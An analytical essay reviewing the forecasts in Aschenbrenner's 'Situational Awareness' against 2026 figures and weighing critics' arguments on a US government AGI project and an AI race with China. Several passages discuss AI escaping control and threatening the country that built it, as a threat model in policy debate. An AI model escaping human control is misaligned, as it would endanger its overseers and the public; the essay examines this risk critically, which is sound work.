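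The electricity prediction is harder to score. Aschenbrenner's essay predicts that AI will use power equal to 5% of American generation in 2026, up from 1–2% in 2024. This figure covers chips worldwide and uses American generation only for scale, so the auditor's comparison with American demand alone was not quite right. Data centres of every kind used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Dubach cites an S&P Global figure of 22% growth in their grid power in 2025. If that rate holds for the United States, they added about one percentage point of national supply in a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires 1.5 to 2 points a year, but part of that increase would be abroad, and some new sites generate their own power, which grid figures omit.

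Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with saying early that power would limit the buildout more than chips would. Buyers of large gas turbines now wait up to six years, and manufacturers have sold their output through 2027. Those waits also count against his estimate that companies could build efficient gas plants in about two years. He was right that technology companies would turn to gas despite their climate pledges. Meta ordered ten gas plants for a site in Louisiana, and Microsoft and Chevron joined a 5 GW project in West Texas. Neither place is near the Pennsylvania shale he based his calculations on.

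### The $100 billion of revenue

Aschenbrenner made this prediction twice. At the start of his chapter on the buildup, he describes AI revenue as "plausibly hitting a $100B annual run rate for companies like Google or Microsoft" by about 2026. A run rate is the revenue of a short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. A few pages later, he extrapolates "very naively" that "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would reach "a $100B revenue run rate from AI (products and API)" in mid-2026.

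The first wording could mean several companies together, but the second must mean a single company, since he adds that $100 billion would be a large part of such a company's business. Reviewers have still applied different tests. The 2025 auditor compared companies one at a time, and Dubach looked at Google, which had not reached $100 billion by May 2026. The March 2026 reviewer called revenue the clearest miss and gave $60 billion as the best figure so far. That figure is hard to match to any one company, because Microsoft's AI business stood at $37 billion that quarter and a reader put Anthropic at about $20 billion, so it was either a mistake or a total for several companies. Another reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two, with the deadline still months away, was not that bad.

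If he meant one large technology company, he was wrong. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft reported that its AI business had passed $37 billion a year in revenue, up 123%. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach $100 billion around the middle of 2027, a year late. *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, passed $100 billion in annual revenue by the summer. But Azure also sells storage and ordinary computing, so this does not make the prediction correct.

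Anthropic, which was not on his list, came closer. Its run rate was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, 2026). By 31 October it had reached about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). If it kept growing at its July-to-October rate, Anthropic would pass $100 billion around the end of January 2027. The company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

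For the industry as a whole, the prediction came true almost on time. Willison gives OpenAI's run rate in August as over $40 billion, so the two laboratories' combined run rate had passed $100 billion within a month or two of the middle of the year. Including Microsoft, Google and others would make the date earlier, but it would count some money twice, because laboratories pay part of their revenue to cloud companies.

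The mid-2026 date came from loose arithmetic. Aschenbrenner assumed a revenue run rate of $10 billion in early 2025, doubling every six months, which would reach $100 billion after 20 months, in autumn 2026. Starting instead from the $2 billion that OpenAI had in February 2024, the same growth rate gives December 2026. On that second projection, a company would have had a little over $80 billion at the end of October, which is almost exactly what Anthropic had. OpenAI, whose revenue he was extrapolating, was at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). His growth rate was a good guess for the leading company, although the leader changed from OpenAI to Anthropic.

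### Models and the job of an AI researcher

When the essay came out, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People with doctorates in the relevant field scored about 80%. Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat the test within "the next generation or two" of models. Dubach reports scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and says this took about 18 months. As far as exams can show, machines have also outpaced college graduates on schedule, although Aschenbrenner never defined "outpace".

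Dubach also praises the prediction that models would improve by thinking for longer before they answer, but gives Aschenbrenner too much credit for it. OpenAI released o1, which works this way, a few months after the essay, and Dubach writes that Aschenbrenner had predicted a kind of model that did not yet exist. But Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until April, wrote in a footnote that "people are working on this", and OpenAI must already have been developing o1 to release it within months.

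One technical prediction has gone badly. He wrote that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would have "a much harder time competing" once laboratories stopped publishing their methods. A reader of the March 2026 review who keeps a running scorecard marks this as the only clear error so far, because Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and Qwen trail the leaders by just three to six months. This may be partly because Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones, in which case secrecy did matter but was easier to get around than he thought.

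The headline prediction, that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, has until the end of 2027 to come true. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share rose very fast, but models probably took over the easiest work first, so they may take over the remaining three-quarters more slowly.

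In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is consistent with the essay's slower timetable, which has research going 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every four months instead of every seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

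Research also takes judgment, which Anthropic tested by giving Claude real research sessions up to a difficult point and comparing its next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% by April 2026. However, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, these were sessions in which the researcher had gone on to take a wrong turn, so the test was easier than a comparison with researchers' usual decisions. Anthropic added that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

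### The scorecard

| Prediction | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster draws 1 GW | 2026 | Met by the largest site; not shown for a single training run | Epoch AI |
| Largest cluster equals 1 million H100s | 2026 | Met if Colossus 2 reached its projected 1.4 million | Epoch AI |
| World AI investment of $500 billion | 2026 | Probably exceeded; four companies planned up to $740 billion, not all for AI | Fortune |
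| World AI investment above $1 trillion | 2027 | Open | – |
| Tens of millions of AI chips shipped | 2026 | Probably met | June 2025 audit; Epoch AI |
| AI power equal to 5% of US electricity | 2026 | Unclear | June 2025 audit; Dubach |
| $100 billion AI run rate at one big technology company | Mid-2026 | Missed; Microsoft had $37 billion in the March quarter | Microsoft |
| The same, for the whole industry | Mid-2026 | Met by August at the latest | Willison |
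| Models master GPQA | One or two generations | Met | Dubach |
| Models outpace college graduates | 2025–26 | Met on exams; no agreed measure for whole jobs | Dubach |
| Open-source models struggle to compete | "Coming years" | Mostly wrong so far | Reader's running scorecard |
| Models can do an AI researcher's work | End of 2027 | Open; Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August | Anthropic |

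### How much credit the score deserves

Aschenbrenner's correct predictions are less impressive because many specialists expected the same things. He took his growth rates largely from Epoch AI, and he pointed out that the chip company AMD had already forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which he took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending. The press had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster for 2028. The essay's second page lists his other sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Dubach thinks that anyone who read AMD's investor presentations and SemiAnalysis, a publication on the chip industry, could have worked out most of the predictions. He thinks the new part was that Aschenbrenner tied them together in one story with dates.

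The numbers were not widely accepted outside that circle of specialists, even in industries that the buildout depended on. American utilities expected electricity demand to grow by 4.7% over five years. TSMC expected its AI business to grow by 50% a year, which Aschenbrenner called "glacial". Given that, he deserves credit, though more for believing the specialists' forecasts than for improving on them.

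The rows of the table are also less independent than they look, because a new gigawatt data centre adds to the largest cluster, world investment, chip shipments and power use all at once. Four correct predictions about these quantities are closer to one correct prediction, that large technology companies would keep multiplying their spending. They also test only the part of the argument for AGI about how much computing there would be. The last row is the only test of whether that much computing produces a machine able to do research.

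AI spending depends on what the spenders believe about AI. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the boom is investment-led". Companies order chips years before the resulting models earn anything, so some of his figures for 2026 partly reflected what boards had already planned in 2024. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase and lease agreements, nearly all for computing, at $900.9 billion, or about 11 years of revenue at the company's October rate. A company signs contracts like these because it expects AI to become far more valuable. When spending then rises on schedule, it confirms the forecast of executives' beliefs more directly than the forecast of what AI will be able to do.

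Belief in AGI and the technology reinforce each other, since extra chips produce better models, which persuade more people to invest. This can reverse if customers do not pay. Revenue is the better test because most customers buy what a model can do for them now and do not need to believe in AGI. OpenAI's revenue run rate in November was about 20% below its own expectations, according to Forlini, and the company expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, almost as much as that run rate.

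## The argument for an American AGI project

Private companies are paying for nearly all of this buildout, but Aschenbrenner did not expect them to stay in charge of what it produces. He makes the case for government control in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *IV. The Project*. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage.
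2. China can compete for it, by building faster than the United States and stealing American methods.
3. Private laboratories cannot protect their models from foreign spies, and nobody should trust a chief executive with command of such a weapon.
4. Making superintelligence safe will take time, and only a country with a clear lead will have time to spare.
5. So the US government will take charge of the work, and it should.

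### A decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the first step is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and about equal in numbers to the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights. He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would then equal the coalition's lead in 1991. He thinks even a few months might be decisive.

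Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors would find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is the most speculative part of the argument. A deterrent works if a few warheads survive, so the attacker would have to destroy or intercept almost all of them. Drones and factories also take time to build, however quickly AI designs them. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow progress. Governments might still act without proof if they suspected that a rival could gain such an advantage.

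### China's route

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could still compete to build AGI despite American restrictions on chip exports, although many people in the industry thought otherwise. Chinese factories could apparently already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's version delivered a third to a half of the performance for the same money. Making the processors is a small part of what a data centre costs, so he thought China could afford the difference. China was also better placed to supply the electricity, having added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

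He expected American laboratories to have better algorithms, an advantage worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But an insider could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call, and he considered the laboratories' security so poor that China could steal the algorithms. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would also save China the cost of training.

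Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Leopold Model*, reviewed the full argument and showed Aschenbrenner a draft. Mowshowitz agreed that security at AI labs was poor but put the chance that China or any other country would become a serious rival at only about 50%. Chinese models have since come within months of the American leaders, which supports Aschenbrenner's view. But if Chinese developers narrowed the gap partly by training on the outputs of American models, securing the model weights would not have stopped them.

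### Why not leave it to the laboratories

Aschenbrenner writes that he would almost never want the government to run an industry, and that he felt the same about AGI until he joined an AI lab. Dubach finds his position inconsistent, since "a libertarian does not nationalise", but Aschenbrenner puts superintelligence in the same category as nuclear weapons, which most libertarians would leave to the state.

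His first reason is security. If stealing the weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, he doubts that any private company could prevent the theft. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a secure government facility, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards for the data centres. He thinks security alone justifies a government project.

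The other reason is that an executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner would rather trust institutions that have lasted, a position he calls Burkean after the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke. The US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for two centuries. He writes that the laboratories' own arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He evidently means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

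In his interview with Aschenbrenner, Patel objected that a president with superintelligence could stage a coup as easily as a chief executive could. He said that American institutions had nearly broken several times and that those of most other countries had broken. He preferred to let several companies check one another. Aschenbrenner replied that there would be only two or three companies, and that they would race each other.

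His own account of dictatorship weakens his appeal to old institutions. He warns that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would no longer have to fear a coup, but the same would be true of an American president, because the officers who might refuse an illegal order would no longer matter. He told Patel that the AIs would have to follow the constitution as generals do now, so this check on the government depends on first solving the problem of controlling AI.

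### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues for a national project to build superintelligence from the same fear that often leads people who worry about AI safety to want slower development. He expects a period when AI is rapidly improving itself and nobody fully understands the results. Its makers may then need to stop for six months, or move much of their computing from building stronger models to controlling the ones they have. He calls this spending some of the lead. A six-month pause would leave the United States 18 months ahead if China were two years behind, but would give China the lead if it were only two months behind.

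A single project would also end the race among American companies, each of which might otherwise fear that pausing would help the others. And it would prevent foreign theft of the model weights, which matters because a laboratory's precautions achieve little if a less careful government is running a stolen copy of its model.

Aschenbrenner thinks it is fanciful to hope that a treaty could offer a safer way to gain time. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, a country that cheats could win outright, and each side will expect the other to try. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise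 not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation. A Chinese government that foresaw this would have a strong reason to attack American data centres first, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous".

In Mowshowitz's corrected version of Aschenbrenner's argument, a close race almost certainly ends badly for everyone, and some degree of nationalisation is the only way to avoid such a race. Mowshowitz reports that Aschenbrenner rejected the reading that winning the race is all that matters.

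Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic about controlling superintelligence, but he still thought a lead would help. He loosely guessed a 10% chance of solving the problem with little time and 40% with several extra years. He also pointed out that the plan works only within a narrow range of difficulty. If the problem is easy, the extra time is unnecessary and hurrying to get ahead only adds risk, while if it is very hard, two years will not be enough. The leader also has to recognise when to stop, and then stop. The first step of the argument makes the fourth harder, because a government that believes a few months can decide a war will be reluctant to give up six of them.

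A critic writing in *The AI guys meet national security* (2024) doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence, and found it strange that someone who expected one within years would worry so much about China.

### What The Project would be

Aschenbrenner expects officials to gradually take AGI more seriously. In 2025 or 2026, large AI revenues and models that solve problems better than people with doctorates would get their attention. Agents that automate office work would follow, along with a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. In 2026 or 2027, people in Washington would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2028, the leading laboratories would have merged, more or less voluntarily, Congress would have appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would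 have moved to a secure site.

He bases the suddenness on Covid. In late February 2020 he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while the mayor of New York encouraged people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He bases the slow start on the Manhattan Project. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The government set up a committee and gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, but the full programme began only in December 1941.

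In both cases the government eventually acted, during an emergency that nobody could ignore, a pandemic in one and a world war in the other. AI might not cause such an emergency until very late. Scientists reached a consensus on climate change, which Aschenbrenner cites in the chapter on China to show that treaties disappoint, but no comparable crash programme followed. *The AI guys meet national security* accused him of imagining a "political singularity", after which America's polarised politics and slow regulators would no longer get in the way.

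In Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would not have to own the laboratories. He compares the relationship to the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons under contract, and he imagines a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. He told Patel that it would resemble Operation Warp Speed, in which the government promised to buy Covid vaccines and private companies developed them. In a footnote he notes that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one.

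Under the proposal, companies would get the civilian uses later, much as Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner. Patel doubted this would happen again, because Boeing needed customers after the war, while a company with robot factories and a scientific lead of decades might need nothing from anyone outside the project. Aschenbrenner said the distribution of wealth was a separate issue and would be "rough".

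He proposes two tiers of foreign partners. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would pool their resources with the United States, as Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to do for the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement. Other countries, including dictatorships, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it.

### Prediction and recommendation

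In one paragraph near the start of the chapter, Aschenbrenner writes "we will need" six times, always about the government. In the next paragraph he says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning it concerns what will happen, not what should. Later he calls The Project "the only sane one" of the options. The table separates the descriptive claims in these chapters from the normative ones.

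| Subject | What he predicts | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028 | No private company should have sole command of superintelligence |
| Timing | The government will act late and clumsily | It should start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion |
| Laboratories | They will merge, more or less voluntarily | They should tighten security at once and work with the military and intelligence agencies |
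| Congress | It will appropriate trillions of dollars | The Senate should confirm the key officials |
| Other countries | A coalition of democracies will form | The coalition should share peaceful benefits with countries that accept its rules |

The phrase "we will need" states what a goal requires without recommending the goal. Someone who says "we will need a boat to reach the island" has not told anyone to go there. The phrase becomes a recommendation only for people who share the goal, and Aschenbrenner chooses goals that nearly all his readers share, such as keeping superintelligence away from spies and surviving its arrival.

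The prediction and the recommendation also require different evidence. The prediction depends on what officials will come to believe, so it could come true even if superintelligence gave no decisive advantage. As Mowshowitz points out, even a reader who would not mind China winning should expect American officials to try to prevent it. The recommendation could be right even if Washington ignored it, because it depends on whether a government project would be better than the alternatives.

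The most charitable interpretation is that Aschenbrenner predicts the project will exist and recommends only that it be early, competent and accountable. This relies on one of his own headings, "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". It fits much of what he writes, including his complaint that hardly anyone has thought about how to organise the project, and his admission to Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about a government project. But it does not fit "the only sane one", which is a judgment about whether the project should exist at all. Nor does it fit the end of the chapter on China, where he writes that "we must build AI for American defense", or *V. Parting Thoughts*, where "America must lead" is one of the three tenets of AGI realism, a position he clearly holds.

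The recommendation also relies partly on the prediction. Aschenbrenner reasons that if a government project is inevitable, it is better to start early than late. If there were instead an even chance of it never happening, pressing for an early start would make the project more likely, and he would have to show that the country was better off with it than without it. Several critics have also objected that calling a race inevitable may help to start one.

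### Tabarrok's objection

In July 2024, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok challenged the claim that a government AGI project was inevitable. He accepted that investment would grow enormously, that it would produce AI able to automate every cognitive job, and that military competition would depend on it. But electricity also spread quickly, gave great power to those who had it and became essential to every army, and no government launched a Manhattan Project for it. The same was true of steel, explosives and computing. The government is only a customer for most such technologies, and often not the largest one.

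He reasons that a government can usually protect a weapon by guarding the last few steps of its production. A country with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers, so the government can leave the rest of the industry open. Nuclear weapons are an exception because governments control so much of their production.

Tabarrok thought AI would be more like electricity, and argued this using Aschenbrenner's own idea of unhobbling. If a raw model needs tools, software and background knowledge before it is useful, the military can buy the model from a private supplier and keep its own additions secret. For example, the makers of the coding agent Devin had greatly improved GPT-4's performance at programming without owning a model.

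The best answer is that with AI the hardest step comes earlier, when the model is trained. One reader, who worked at an AI startup, replied that a few engineers there had built good supporting software in a few months. A rival would find it much harder to reproduce the training, which might take a $100 billion cluster, but a thief could copy the trained model. The reader compared training to enriching uranium, which is the difficult stage of making a bomb and the one that governments watch most closely.

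Tabarrok's concessions strengthen this answer. He agreed that governments would fight to keep others out if AGI were a single system that could complete any task on command. The electricity comparison suits the models of 2024, which needed a lot of help, but he had also granted the premise of AI that could automate every cognitive job. Such a system could do much of the secret final work itself, so a stolen AGI might help someone design a bomber in a way that stolen electricity would not.

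Still, this shows only that the government would insist on protecting the weights, which it could do without merging the companies. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expected Washington to increase its control gradually. They listed thirteen sets of measures, including reporting rules, permanent government liaisons inside laboratories, seats on company boards and approval of large training runs. They considered a single government-led project unlikely because several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion each, had built their plans around AI and would resist, and because officials tended to credit private competition for America's lead. A government could also seek full control too late. Other readers of Tabarrok's reply suggested that capable models and the chips to run them might by then have spread too widely.

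Aschenbrenner's wording makes this disagreement hard to settle. He predicts "some form of government AGI project", and a relationship with the government like Boeing's would count. If a security contract and a few inspectors also count, the prediction is almost certain to come true but not very informative. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of AI, warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Aschenbrenner's more detailed predictions are a better test. He expects that by 2028 the leading laboratories will have merged, their core researchers will be working at a secure site, and Congress will have approved trillions of dollars in spending.

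## The objection that such writing helps create the race

Some predictions come true because people believe them. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Critics of *Situational Awareness* fear that a race to superintelligence could begin in the same way. American officials would read that a race with China is coming and that the loser will be at the winner's mercy, so they would start racing, and China would respond. The forecast would then look accurate partly because Aschenbrenner had published it.

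One reader in safety circles, who agreed with much of his account of AI progress, felt that the series was "deliberately written to meme a narrative into existence". An author's intentions are hard to prove, but the best versions of the objection do not depend on them.

### National survival or human survival

In July 2024 another critic argued on a forum for effective altruists that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the danger he claimed to describe. The argument uses securitisation, a theory from international relations. People securitise an issue when they present it as a threat to survival and their audience accepts that it justifies extraordinary measures. The number of deaths does not determine which issues people securitise. The critic imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb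 the plant, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a normal response.

Anyone who securitises an issue also has to say whose survival is at stake. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied two answers, humanity's and the nation's, in work summarised on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Governments that see a technology as a threat to humanity have a reason to restrain themselves together, but if each sees it as a threat to the nation, because a rival might get it first, each has a reason to build it. Sears found that great powers fail to protect humanity when they see the threat mainly as national, because they then fear one another more than they fear the technology.

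One of his three case studies is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a global authority over every part of the nuclear fuel cycle that could lead to weapons, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. Individual countries would have kept only the peaceful uses. That June, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations and told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005). The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union would not agree to go without a bomb while the United States had one.

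This case supports only part of the critic's argument. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that builds on Sears, describes President Truman as half persuaded of the need for international control and says Stalin seems never to have considered it. A better argument might have won Truman over, but an American writer probably couldn't have persuaded Stalin. Sears also lists the balance of power among the causes of failure, and an essay can't change that. In some cases the national story may result from the rivalry more than it causes it.

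Experts have sometimes persuaded governments to treat a danger as shared. The critic counts the responses to the ozone hole and nuclear winter as at least partial successes, and gives scientists some of the credit. Countries also negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, during the Cold War. AI safety circles have more money than the atomic scientists had, and some of their members hold influential positions. The critic therefore thinks Aschenbrenner could have chosen a different message, and that he picked the one more likely to have an effect over the one more likely to do good.

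Part of the evidence about Aschenbrenner's message comes from word counts. The critic found "national security" 31 times in the series and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one clearly means the danger that AGI poses to everyone. Such counts are crude, since Aschenbrenner spends a whole chapter on controlling superintelligence, but they fit what he says about his own fears. He writes that the scenario that "most keeps me up at night" is the theft of an automated researcher's weights by China or another adversary. He dismisses a pause in AI development in a few words.

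The critic expects this framing to narrow governments' choices. A government that thinks it is fighting for survival will treat a safety rule as a delay, whereas in ordinary politics it can weigh the rule's benefits and drawbacks. It will also move decisions into the security establishment, where people who raise doubts lose influence, as the scientists who wanted international control of nuclear weapons did after 1945.

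A bolder part of the argument is that Aschenbrenner could be shortening the timeline he claimed to predict. If AGI turned out to cost ten or a hundred times more than he expected, perhaps only a government could pay for it, and it would do so only if it believed the nation's survival was at stake. His writing spreads that belief. Private companies have so far raised the money themselves, which weakens this point.

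Critics also object to Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which comes from outside safety circles, describes how talk of imminent AGI makes the industry's present course look unavoidable and essential to American dominance. People rarely organise against something they think is certain to happen. Aschenbrenner also divides the world into a few hundred people who understand and everyone else, who has yet to "wake up", which lets his supporters treat disagreement as ignorance.

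### The German bomb that nobody was building

Aschenbrenner writes that the few hundred may "go down in history like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller", three physicists who worked on the atomic bomb. Szilard is an awkward model. He, Einstein and Enrico Fermi pressed for an American bomb mainly because they feared a German one. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief and the physicists in the German programme thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. No other country had a serious programme either, so the Americans had no rival to race. The Soviet Union got its bomb sooner by stealing secrets from the American project. Einstein and Szilard later described their part in that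 project as the greatest mistake of their lives.

American experts made a similar error in the late 1950s, when they believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. By then the United States had rushed its own missiles into service, and ever since, presidents have had only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

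Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were right to urge the project in 1942, given what they knew. They recommend gathering better intelligence and listening to people who doubt the threat. They consider this especially important for AI because a country can fake progress in software more easily than in missiles.

For China, the comparison with 1942 raises two questions, whether it can compete and whether it is trying to. Aschenbrenner's view that it can compete has held up well, since Chinese models now trail the American leaders by only months. Whether it is trying to is still an open question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) said that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A country can build good commercial models without that aim. If that is right, an American crash programme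 could create the opponent that was supposed to justify it, and would give that opponent something worth stealing. Aschenbrenner would reply that by the time China's intentions are clear it may be too late to catch up, which the scientists of 1942 also believed about Germany.

However, rivals do not always react to each other so directly. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence policy, cites three Cold War studies of arms races, all prompted by concern that the idea of action and reaction had misguided American policy. If China's leaders make decisions about AI mainly for domestic reasons, an American project or essay would provoke them less than the critics fear.

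### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of a race can answer historical parallels by saying that superintelligence is different. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) avoid this problem by arguing from the advocates' own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

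The most immediate is war. If China knew that the United States was about to gain the power to disarm it, it would have a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could escape this danger in only three ways:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
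- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres.
- China might expect to win, but only if the race was so close that neither side had any time to spare for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace, and if it cannot, an attack may be its only way to stop the project.

Public writing contributes to this danger because Chinese officials can read it too. Katzke and Futerman observe that advocates of a race give China and Russia clear reasons to worry. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War would alarm Chinese officials just as much.

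The next danger is losing control of the system. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves so suddenly that rivals cannot catch up or intervene in time. But a sudden jump also leaves less time to test whether methods that controlled one model still work on its successor. And an AI able to defeat the world's armies would threaten the country that built it if it escaped control.

The last danger is that an American victory could concentrate power and so end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. The few people in command of superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals. Patel had raised a version of this objection with Aschenbrenner. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes the danger worse, because the builders would have to work fast and in secret, leaving no time for public debate about safeguards.

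Aschenbrenner largely concedes the first two dangers but still favours a race, because he expects any treaty to collapse. The disagreement is therefore about whether the two governments could trust each other to hold back.

Whether rivals race to build AGI depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

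| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States on average, while racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, about 11%. With payoffs like these, inspectors would not have to be very reliable for an agreement to work.

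The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is only 2 in the table. If American leaders valued it at 12, they would race even if China were certain to hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The value they give it depends on how confident they are that they can avoid a war and control what they build.

Another of the paper's examples shows how much this confidence matters. In it, an American government is 90% sure that it could control superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for abstaining, so the government builds. For it to abstain, a treaty would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. If the government were 99% sure of control, the treaty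 would have to reduce that chance to below 1%, which would be very demanding for any inspection system.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspection to be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see and would differ from civilian AI. The second reason looks weak in 2026, because the same companies train their most advanced models and serve ordinary customers, often at the same sites. An inspector could count the chips but would also have to know what they were computing. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make an agreement harder to check.

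### Tegmark's suicide race

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, thinks it is the probable outcome, so his argument is simpler. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he attacks what Amodei and RAND call the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny its rivals advanced chips and offer the benefits to countries that took its side. Aschenbrenner's plan is similar, and Tegmark names him among the strategy's supporters.

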